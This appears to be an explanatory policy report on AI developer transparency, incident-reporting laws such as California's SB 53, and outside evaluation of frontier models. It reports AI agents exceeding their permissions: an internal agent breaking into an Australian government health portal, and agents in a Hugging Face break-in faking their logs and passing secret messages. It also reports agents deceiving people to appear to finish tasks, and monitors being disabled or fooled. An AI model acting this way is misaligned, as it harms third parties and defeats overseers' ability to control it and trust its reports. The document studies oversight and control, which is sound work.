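The most systematic measure of disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academic researchers launched in October 2023. They check each company's disclosures against 100 indicators, which cover the resources used to build a model, the model itself and its use. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) describes the original method, and *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) records the improvement that followed.

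| Edition | Companies or groups | Source of information | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Researchers searched public documents | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Developers submitted reports | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven companies submitted reports; researchers gathered information on six | 41 | 95 |

Much of the rise in 2024 came from companies supplying previously unpublished information on request, for an average of 16.6 indicators each. The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because the researchers had revised the indicators, as Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* points out. They also added companies, including xAI, which scored 14.

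Some of the decline occurred because companies disclosed less, though. Wan and colleagues found that some had stopped releasing information they used to publish. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. Scores fell by 37 points at Mistral, 29 at Meta, 14 at OpenAI, 6 at Google and 5 at Anthropic. The revised indicators account for an unknown share of these drops.

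The index also covers much more than AGI risk. IBM's record score of 95 partly reflects openness about matters such as training data, and does not show that IBM knows more than Anthropic about containing a dangerous model. Wan and colleagues suggest that the largest developers, which scored near the middle, want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but have little reason to aim for a very high one.

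The AI Safety Index is closer to the subject, but it relies more on opinion. For the Summer 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute gathered evidence on 37 indicators, and seven experts graded nine companies in the areas they knew. On a scale where an A is 4.0, Anthropic averaged 2.66, OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01 and Meta 1.32. The other five averaged below 0.9. The top three got grades from B- to B+ for sharing information, but none got above a D+ for preparing for existential risk. In these experts' view, a company can publish a good deal about its risks without having a credible plan for the worst ones.

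The institute cannot check what companies tell it and has to assume that official statements are true. In the institute's survey, only OpenAI explained how outside testing related to its internal use of models. It said that some testing finished only after a period of broad internal use.

### Does publication change what developers do?

In July 2026, one company's disclosure apparently led another to look for problems it had missed. According to a letter to Anthropic from the office of US Rep. Casar, based on the company's own written account, Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a containment failure. Anthropic then found that its own models had been involved in similar incidents, the earliest in April. The letter adds that nothing in that account suggests Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught them.

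Publication also leads to corrections. Anthropic amended its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview three days after releasing it, to clarify that red-teaming had covered one key component of its monitoring system rather than the whole system. METR (2026) reviewed part of the February risk report and expected Anthropic to revise the public version in line with its comments. Unlike ordinary readers, METR saw five passages missing from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

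Publication has done less to make companies keep promises that become hard to keep. In the first version of its framework, in 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic dropped that unconditional commitment in February 2026. It now promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match the model, but only while it believes it has a significant lead.

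Anthropic's reason is that pausing alone would let the least careful companies set the pace, but competition was already foreseeable when it made the original promise. Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people had relied on that promise when making important decisions.

Smaller changes can matter as well. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had missed a three-month testing deadline by three days, and it extended the interval to six months. In May 2026, it changed its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons from AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic said the new version follows the actual threat more closely. The models covered in its August risk report might well have met the old threshold, since the report stated that they might give people trying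 to make such weapons significant help but did not meet the new threshold.

Mowshowitz now takes these frameworks "seriously" but not "literally". He expects a company to change a threshold if crossing it seems harmless, and to act on an obvious danger even if its models have not technically crossed a threshold. If he is right, the frameworks describe how a company thinks about risk but are a poor guide to what it will do in a particular case.

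A published promise can still be useful after a company breaks or changes it, because others can compare the versions. Anthropic keeps its old frameworks online, so outsiders can trace the pause commitment it dropped. Casar could use the company's own dates to question its ability to detect incidents. Some laws now require companies to publish frameworks, which regulators can then hold them to. California's lawsuit against OpenAI may also give a court reason to examine what OpenAI has said about its safeguards. Charnock and colleagues think such a record leaves companies little incentive to mislead.

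That seems too optimistic where nobody else can find out the truth. It also does little about honest mistakes. Anthropic's February risk report did not consider the contractor platforms, and outsiders could not notice the omission until Anthropic found it and published the correction.

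## What developers must report to governments

Anthropic found the disabled filters itself and chose to disclose them publicly. Since January 1, 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required large developers to publish certain documents and report some risks and incidents to the state. A similar New York law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and a code of practice under the EU's AI Act has similar provisions. These rules turn some voluntary promises into legal duties. They have done less to make companies report accidents, partly because California's definition of a reportable incident excludes the best-known accidents of 2026.

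### California's SB 53

State senator Scott Wiener first proposed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and signed Wiener's narrower SB 53 a year later, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the new bill "very light-touch". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains the thinking behind it. AI changes so fast that detailed rules might entrench the wrong precautions, so companies design their own and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check their claims. Under SB 53, however, the state has few ways to do this, because officials review incident reports but no clause lets them inspect a developer or run their own tests.

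AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the full text of the law, which applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who has trained or started to train such a model is a frontier developer. A *large* frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers. A start-up with $200 million in revenue and a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations would have to report critical safety incidents and publish basic facts about each release. It would not need a safety framework, and the law's civil penalty would not apply if it failed to report.

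SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework covering ten topics, including its danger thresholds, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of internal use, such as a model getting around oversight. The company must also follow the framework, so breaking a published promise can now be illegal. It can still change a promise if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. The law was already in force when Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, and it does not prohibit such a change.

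When a large developer makes a new frontier model available to a third party, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It can do this in a system card. The requirement does not apply to models kept inside the company.

The law covers internal models through a separate, confidential report. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, a large developer must send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. As Charnock and colleagues point out, the law does not specify what the company should disclose about internal deployment. A company could comply with either a detailed account of how its agents get around monitoring or a one-page reassurance.

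A developer must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. For a company that barely meets the revenue test, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of annual revenue.

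### New York, the EU and the revoked federal order

New York's RAISE Act borrows most of its wording from SB 53. The amending bill on the New York State Senate's website has the same thresholds and the same definition of an incident, but it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident after they determine that one has occurred or learn enough to reasonably believe so. The reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The office must also agree to any change in the three-month schedule for internal-use summaries. Large developers must register with the office and pay a proportionate share of its costs. Illinois has a similar law that also requires developers to undergo audits.

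The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore fall under the EU's rules but not California's or New York's. The Act requires developers of such models to report serious incidents. They can show compliance by signing the Code of Practice, a voluntary code that the European Commission published in July 2025. Developers that sign it send the EU's AI Office a framework and a report on each model. According to Charnock and colleagues, this report must describe the model's use "in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models", which includes use inside the company. They find the code no more specific than SB 53 about what such a description should contain.

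| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | AI Act and Code of Practice (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only for developers with over $500 million in revenue | Same | Models presumed to pose systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations |
| Content | Public framework and release reports; confidential internal-use summaries and incident reports | Same, plus registration | Framework, model reports and serious-incident reports |
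| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | EU AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

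President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, required developers to report at an earlier stage. According to Kolt and colleagues, it required information about the training of powerful models, who owned and possessed their weights, and the results of red-teaming. The threshold was 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on genetic sequences. Neither California's law nor New York's replaces the training requirement, so a developer can begin a training run of any size without telling either state.

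### Why the reports are confidential

Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page links to a secure portal for incident reports and the internal-use summaries. Members of the public can also file incident reports. Both kinds of document are exempt from California's Public Records Act, so journalists cannot obtain them through a records request. The legislature justified the exemption by saying that publication could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. This makes sense for a report describing an unrepaired server flaw, which other attackers could exploit. The reason weakens once the owner has fixed the flaw, but the exemption has no end date.

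Instead of the reports, the public gets the frameworks and release documents, plus an annual summary of incidents. Companies may redact the documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe the kind of information they removed and why, and keep the original for five years. Cal OES must remove names from the annual summary and combine the incidents. So few companies train frontier models that it will be hard to make the summary informative without revealing which ones reported incidents. If one company reported one incident in a year, almost any detail could identify that company.

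California's first summary is due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an official list of reports owed to the legislature. New York's first will follow a year later. California's summary covers only incidents, so the public will not learn from it about risks that companies found in their internal use of models. Cal OES has express permission to share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but that clause does not mention the internal-use summaries. New York's office may share both.

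KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* notes that in California a company must disclose a data breach, but no rule requires a developer to tell the public that its models have escaped.

### What counts as an incident

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident as any one of these events:

1. Someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
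2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer or user loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

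A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers only incidents in which a model helps to make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

The breach of an Australian government portal in June 2026 is a good test of this definition because the facts are unusually well documented. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. Early on June 19, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it turned to a statistics portal for Australia's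 public health insurance scheme, Medicare, and found a way to run commands on the server without a password. It read parts of the program files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said there was no sign of a broader compromise of the network, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

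No part of California's definition seems to cover this. The agent broke into a government server but did not touch any model's weights. An autonomous cyberattack is a type of conduct that can create a catastrophic risk, but the damage was nowhere near $1 billion. OpenAI had arguably lost control of the agent, but nobody was hurt. The remaining item, deception, is the only one that does not require harm. The exception for tests designed to elicit deception would probably not apply, because the internal evaluation was about finding information. But the agent got around Australia's defences, and the published accounts do not describe it deceiving OpenAI.

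The EU's code might have covered the incident, since it sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. But the target was in Australia and the agent was internal, so it is unclear whether the EU's rules applied.

It is less clear whether the Hugging Face break-in of July had to be reported. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a state hearing on August 10 that it "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Nobody was injured, which rules out two of the four items, and the harm was again far too small to be catastrophic. But METR's investigation, published later in August, found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking logs looks very much like deceiving a developer's monitoring.

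SB 53 excludes only evaluations designed to elicit deception, and only in its item on deception. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. Snow's conclusion could still be right, because the deception must also demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk, and the law does not specify how to judge that. The company makes the first judgement. It has to state on the form why an incident qualifies, but it has no duty to tell anyone about an incident it decides does not qualify.

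The oddest result of SB 53's definition is that a developer would not have to report the theft of a frontier model's weights, even by a foreign government, until the theft led to an injury or a catastrophe. By then the state could do little about it. The law's whistleblower section uses a wider definition, which also covers stolen weights if the theft causes loss of property. That definition doesn't extend the companies' duty to report, but it shows that the legislature had a broader one available.

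### What a deadline could have changed

About 83 days passed between the Medicare breach and OpenAI's email to Services Australia, the agency in charge of the portal. (Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts from June 18, the American date.) OpenAI apparently did not know about the breach for the first 54 days. Its security team had documented it by August 12, after reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs, and OpenAI sent the email 29 days later. OpenAI attributed this delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*.

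If the breach had counted as a critical safety incident, a 15-day limit starting on August 12 would have expired on August 27, two weeks before the email. New York's 72-hour limit would have expired on August 15. Neither limit would have shortened the first 54 days, because both start only when the company discovers an incident. A strict deadline can even give a company a reason to look less carefully for incidents.

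Australia might not have heard any sooner either. Under SB 53, the report goes to California, and the law does not list foreign governments or victims among those who may receive a copy. Australia could presumably have learned of it through the US federal government, but the law does not guarantee that.

The Australian government also lost time. OpenAI wrote to a mailbox for tips from the public, which staff checked once a day, and they did not see the message for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator did not find out for nine days. Albanese called the way OpenAI had notified the government unacceptable, and Sam Altman acknowledged that OpenAI's procedures had fallen short. A report needs to reach someone who recognises its importance, and a legal duty to report to a named recipient, as in California and New York, at least makes clear where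 to send it.

### Nineteen cases and more than eighty

OpenAI has also been publishing incidents that no law requires it to publish. After reports of its agents misbehaving online, it wrote that it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such incidents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*. On September 16 it released a reporting framework and six cases. It left out the Medicare breach, although it had known about the breach for at least a month and had emailed Services Australia six days earlier. Tom's Hardware explains that, for security reasons, cases affecting third parties go on what OpenAI calls its "Slow Track". OpenAI says it intends to publish a first notice of these "as soon as possible", but the cases that outsiders have most reason to care about can still be the last to appear.

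Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026) put the published total of such incidents at 19 by October 16. California sued the company a month later. According to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, the state alleges that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it lost control of its agents "over 80 times during testing". The state said this was more than the company had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found.

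OpenAI would have published less than a quarter of these events if both figures counted the same kind, but they may not. OpenAI's cases are examples of misaligned behaviour that it selected and wrote up, and one case can involve many agents or several break-ins. California's figure counts losses of control, a term that the company and the state may understand differently, and it comes from one side in a lawsuit. In its reply, OpenAI did not dispute the number but said that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office.

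Even if each of the 19 cases stood for two losses of control, more than 40 would remain unpublished. The state learned the larger number from an investigation by an office with the power to sue, not, as far as anyone has said publicly, from an SB 53 report.

### Objections to the reporting laws

Critics of compute thresholds worry about dangerous models that fall below them. Newsom raised a similar objection when he vetoed SB 1047, warning that a focus on the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". He later signed SB 53, which has the same kind of focus. In that law's findings, the legislature concedes that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that new legislation may then be necessary.

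The main defence of the threshold is still that a developer can calculate its computing power in advance. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and must consider whether people other than the developer could verify that a company is covered. The legislature would have to act on these recommendations for the definitions to change. For now the threshold seems a tolerable way to decide who must report, since the incidents that caused alarm in 2026 came from companies well above the revenue test.

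SB 53's narrow definition of an incident is a more serious fault. Kolt and colleagues recommended in 2024 that developers report near misses as well as actual harm, and they point to aviation as an industry with well-established reporting. Aviation investigators can learn from two planes that almost collided. Apart from a narrow item on deception, SB 53 collects information mainly after people have been hurt, when it is less useful for prevention.

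In response, a Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". An agency that received a report of every failed login and every test in which a model misbehaved would struggle to find the important cases. That is a good reason for some threshold, but not for one that excludes a swarm of agents breaking into another company.

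OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, proposed a middle course in August 2026. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes the reversal, and Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the proposal. It would require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The Hugging Face break-in would clearly qualify, and the Medicare breach probably would if internal files and settings count as confidential information. Because the proposal covers conduct that "could" have these effects, it would also include some near misses. A duty to monitor would also address the 54 days in which OpenAI did not know what its agent had done.

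The proposal concerns harm to third parties, so it would not cover the theft of model weights or a model that sabotaged its own developer's safety research. The passage that Engadget quotes also requires monitoring but does not specify whom the company must tell. It would be simpler to drop the injury requirement from the items on stolen weights and loss of control, and to add a minimum level of seriousness to exclude trivial cases.

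Some critics doubt that agencies have the staff to use the reports they receive. New York addresses this by charging developers for the office that oversees them, but California's SB 53 includes no such charge. Kolt and colleagues suggest sending different reports to different specialists, such as cybersecurity and biosecurity agencies. California's portal belongs to its Cybersecurity Integration Center, which is a sensible recipient for reports of a hack, but less obviously for an assessment of whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

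Hiring will be difficult in any case. Of the people who wrote or advised on *Trust but Verify*, one has since gone to work for Cal OES, one for Anthropic and one, Dean Ball, for OpenAI. Three moves are weak evidence, but they are consistent with the wider worry that companies and regulators are recruiting from the same small group.

### What agencies have done with the reports

Very little information about these reports is public. Cal OES has opened its reporting portal and explained why the Hugging Face break-in did not require a report. It has not announced how many reports it has received, whether any company has sent an internal-use summary, or whether it has acted on one. The confidentiality rules do not clearly forbid it from publishing the number of reports.

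Legislators do not seem to know much more. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Companies may have filed every summary on time and had no incident that met the definition, but an outsider cannot distinguish this from widespread neglect.

Voluntary disclosure has so far produced more visible action than the reporting laws. After OpenAI's late email, Australia set up a taskforce, began a forensic investigation and started reviewing how its agencies handle AI-related cyber incidents. The Australian government plans AI safety legislation for 2027. California's first annual summary may add little, because the official count of incidents for 2026 could be zero if Cal OES has applied Snow's reading consistently and no other incident has qualified.

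## Testing by outside evaluators

When a developer reports an incident, officials learn only what the developer noticed and chose to report. An outside evaluator can produce new evidence by testing the model. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) distinguishes an evaluation, a particular test, from an assessment, a broader judgement that may also draw on documents and interviews. For example, a hacking test is an evaluation, while the conclusion that a company can safely keep using the model is an assessment.

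A model's test score depends partly on the tools and computing budget the evaluator gives it. Frontier models now work through long tasks using tools, memory and repeated attempts. The software that supplies these, called a harness, can determine whether an ability shows up at all. OpenAI cites hacking tests in which the UK's AI Security Institute raised the model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget. Such scores are therefore a lower bound on what a model can do, and an evaluator with a weak harness or little money could honestly report that a dangerous model seemed safe.

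### Levels of access

Most current outside evaluations use black-box access, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). The evaluator sends the model prompts and reads its outputs but cannot inspect its internal workings. Black-box access can vary a good deal, and developers can also give evaluators more than black-box access.

| Access | Question it helps an evaluator answer |
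|---|---|
| Released product | How does the model behave for customers, with its safeguards on? |
| Unreleased model | Is the model dangerous before the public can use it? |
| Version without safeguards | Did a refusal hide an ability? |
| Written reasoning | Did the model cheat, hold back or recognise the test? |
| Weights and internal signals | Does the model have abilities or habits that its answers conceal? |
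| Training data and records | Where did a behaviour come from, and had the model already seen the test? |
| Internal logs | What has the model done in real work at the company? |

Anyone can test a released product, and METR has evaluated DeepSeek and Qwen models without their developers' involvement. But *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that a product's safeguards can hide the model's full abilities, and that limits on use may leave too few results for reliable statistics. A version without safeguards is closer to what someone who stole the weights might have.

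METR interpreted its 2025 tests of GPT-5 with the help of the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces while working towards an answer. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025*, an AI review of this reasoning caught many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose.

An evaluator with deeper access can see the probability the model gives to each possible next word. A model that gives a dangerous answer once in a thousand attempts might pass hundreds of ordinary tests, but the probabilities could reveal the risk much sooner. The evaluator may also be able to train the model further, which can bring out abilities that safety training has suppressed. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, cite an experiment in which teams looked for a hidden objective in a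 model. A team with the weights and training data found it, while a team that could only query the model did not.

Training records matter most after something has gone wrong. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators of AI incidents to find out whether particular reinforcement learning runs rewarded the misbehaviour, which could take weeks or months. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) notes that a regulator who arrives after an incident typically starts with only the model's inputs and outputs. The regulator needs the developer's cooperation to get anything more.

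Evaluators also need time. The EU's Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, had about a week. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues think that evaluators with one to three weeks can often find only obvious problems, because they cannot design new tests or rerun failed ones. The researchers suggest black-box access for minor updates and access to the model's internals for large jumps in ability. During a longer evaluation, however, the developer may keep changing the model and release a version the evaluators did not test.

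### What a sample of logs can rule out

Internal logs record what a model did while working rather than taking a test. There are usually far too many for people to read, so an evaluator might take a sample. Suppose the evaluator picks 1,000 logs at random from a million runs and finds no violation of the company's rules. If a share *p* of all runs contained violations, the chance of finding none would be (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%, so the evaluator can be 95% confident only that violations occurred in no more than about 3,000 of the million runs.

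Checking a random sample of logs may be good enough for minor faults, but not for rare and serious ones. If ten of a million runs contained an attempt to steal the model's weights, a random sample of 1,000 logs would miss all ten about 99% of the time. To have a 95% chance of including at least one, the evaluator would need to sample about 260,000 logs.

The 0.3% figure holds only if the logs are complete and reviewers recognise every violation. If they recognise only half, the upper bound doubles to about 6,000 runs. If the company picks the logs, the calculation is invalid, so an evaluator needs the right to draw the sample. Software can read every log, but the evaluator then has to know how often it misses a violation.

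### How much access an audit needs

Deeper access helps answer some questions more than others. Goyal and colleagues simulated three kinds of audit and varied three resources: access to the model's internals, data (the number of queries or transcripts) and compute. Each simulated auditor was a small neural network trained on examples with known answers, and its size was the measure of compute. They found that the most valuable resource depended on the audit's purpose, and that more of one resource can sometimes make up for a lack of another.

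In the first audit, the network estimated the difference in a simple classifier's average predictions between two groups of people. More queries and a larger network helped, but access to the classifier's internals added little, because the outputs already contained the answer. In the second, the network had to detect whether a developer had dishonestly replaced the model's response to one input with its response to another. A network given only the final yes-or-no prediction did no better than chance, however many queries it had. It improved only when given the score behind the prediction and the model's internal layers.

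The third audit looked for lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a detector with 3,000 transcripts but no internal layers scored 0.90 on average. One with 100 transcripts and a single internal layer scored 0.92, and one with 3,000 transcripts and that layer scored 0.98. Each further layer added 0.01 or less on average.

These results suggest that a company that won't open the whole model could instead offer auditors one layer or many more transcripts. But the lie detectors were trained on models that had been told to lie. With the most data and full access, they averaged 0.99 on that kind of lie and only 0.67 on kinds that weren't in their training data, and extra data sometimes made them worse. The first two audits used tiny classifiers with five inputs, and none of the three tested for dangerous abilities such as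 hacking. Goyal and colleagues also knew the right answers in advance, which a real auditor would not. The study gives lawmakers good reason to specify an audit's purpose before its level of access, but it can't show how much access an audit of a frontier model needs.

### Giving access without giving away secrets

In an outside evaluation, the developer wants to protect its weights and methods, and the evaluator wants to protect its questions. If the questions get into the training data, the next model's score will partly measure memory. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) cite research that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of 31 models. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) object that many schemes for safe access protect only the developer. One such scheme requires the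 developer to read and approve all the evaluator's code.

The simplest protection is a secure room on the developer's premises, where evaluators read documents under supervision. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues note that other industries routinely use such rooms, and also escort and screen visitors. For tests of a model's internals, the developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let evaluators query the internal signals through an interface. An outsider can still work out parts of a model's design from detailed probabilities.

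Evaluators need their own strict confidentiality rules. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a code name.

Outsiders can also study data without seeing it. In a 2023 trial that Beers and Toner (2025) describe in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, the French video platform Dailymotion put data about its recommendations on a secure server and gave researchers fake data in the same format. The researchers used the fake data to write their analysis code, and Dailymotion reviewed it before letting it run on the real data. The researchers found that the platform's algorithm did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos. But Dailymotion could have refused to allow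 the analysis, and Beers and Toner suggest that legislation may have to require companies to allow important research.

A secure enclave can hide both sides' secrets. This is a protected part of a computer whose chip encrypts everything in its memory, so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. The chip also contains a secret key from its manufacturer, which it uses to sign a digital fingerprint of the software it is running. A test would go roughly as follows:

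1. The developer and the evaluator agree on the software, and one of them starts the enclave.
2. Each checks the signed fingerprint to make sure that the enclave is running that software and nothing else.
3. The developer sends in the weights and the evaluator sends in the questions, both encrypted on the way.
4. Each approves the other's code. Either may hide parts of its code if the hidden parts use only functions that cannot send data out.
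5. The enclave runs the test and releases the agreed results, and the host shuts it down.

In an earlier trial, Anthropic and the UK institute ran such a test with GPT-2, an old public model, and a public set of biology questions, so neither risked exposing a secret. In November 2026, Trask and colleagues tested Google's proprietary Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on unpublished questions from AILuminate, a benchmark for harmful answers, with the nonprofit AVERI as evaluator. They also ran a test with Singapore's AI safety institute.

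The pilot still required a lot of trust in Google. The model used some proprietary Google code that the evaluator could not fully inspect, and AVERI accepted this. Outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system to check that it matched the published source. Google also supplied the cloud and the service that verified the fingerprint, even though it was not supposed to see the questions. Half of the pilot's authors worked at Google. Engineers could fix these weaknesses, and Trask and colleagues plan to work on them.

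Scale is another obstacle, because the pilot ran on a single processor and the largest models need many. Trask and colleagues think legal agreements and code review now slow such tests more than the extra computing does. An enclave also does not confirm that the model inside it is the one the company uses elsewhere, so an evaluator would need a separate way to check.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

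METR combined model tests with internal company information in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* to assess whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. The assessment covered February 16 to March 16. It examined each company's use of AI rather than a new product, so METR can repeat it without waiting for a release.

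Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, the models' unedited reasoning, and non-public information about the models' abilities, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast AI was progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote a public report covering all four companies.

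METR organised the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. Means are the harmful actions that agents can take. METR's *Progress Report March - June 2026* lists the evidence, which included six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's infrastructure. Where progress was easy to check, agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting an opponent's moves.

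METR assessed motive by asking whether agents might attempt harmful actions. It gave little weight to artificial demonstrations and relied more on incidents, including some that companies had reported to it privately. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish or to appear to have finished. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

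Opportunity depends on whether the company's safeguards would stop an attempt. The most advanced models needed to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks, so monitors could read it. Monitoring systems had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but they varied in quality and could be disabled or fooled. Some of this evidence came from a METR researcher who worked inside Anthropic.

METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. It published the report in May, about two months after the assessment ended, and the companies might already have had more capable models by then.

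This conclusion is more useful than a test score because it specifies what could go wrong and how far it could go. But METR acknowledged that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability. Any company could withdraw silently, for any reason, until it approved the disclosure of non-public information. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a fifth company joined and then left, perhaps because it disliked what METR found.

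The companies could also redact or anonymise their non-public information. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, so some interesting details that supported its main claims were removed without any note. METR gave the companies a draft and a week's notice, and made minor changes in response, but the companies had no right to approve the public report.

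METR was unusually frank about its incentives. It takes no payment from AI companies and relies mainly on donations, but it uses large amounts of free computing from them and needs their cooperation for future work. It challenged redactions only when it had relatively strong reasons. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, and nothing suggests they are wrong, but the omissions make the report a poor guide to which company is safest.

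### The evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under stricter terms in June 2026. OpenAI provided the final model, a version without the usual restrictions, the unedited reasoning and updated answers to METR's questionnaire from the Frontier Risk Report. METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account.

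METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would review its report only for confidential information, and it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result of the review. METR could freely publish anything that relied only on public information, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. An approved report can be honest, but the public might not find out about one that OpenAI blocked. Evaluators and companies argued more openly about publication rights later in the year.

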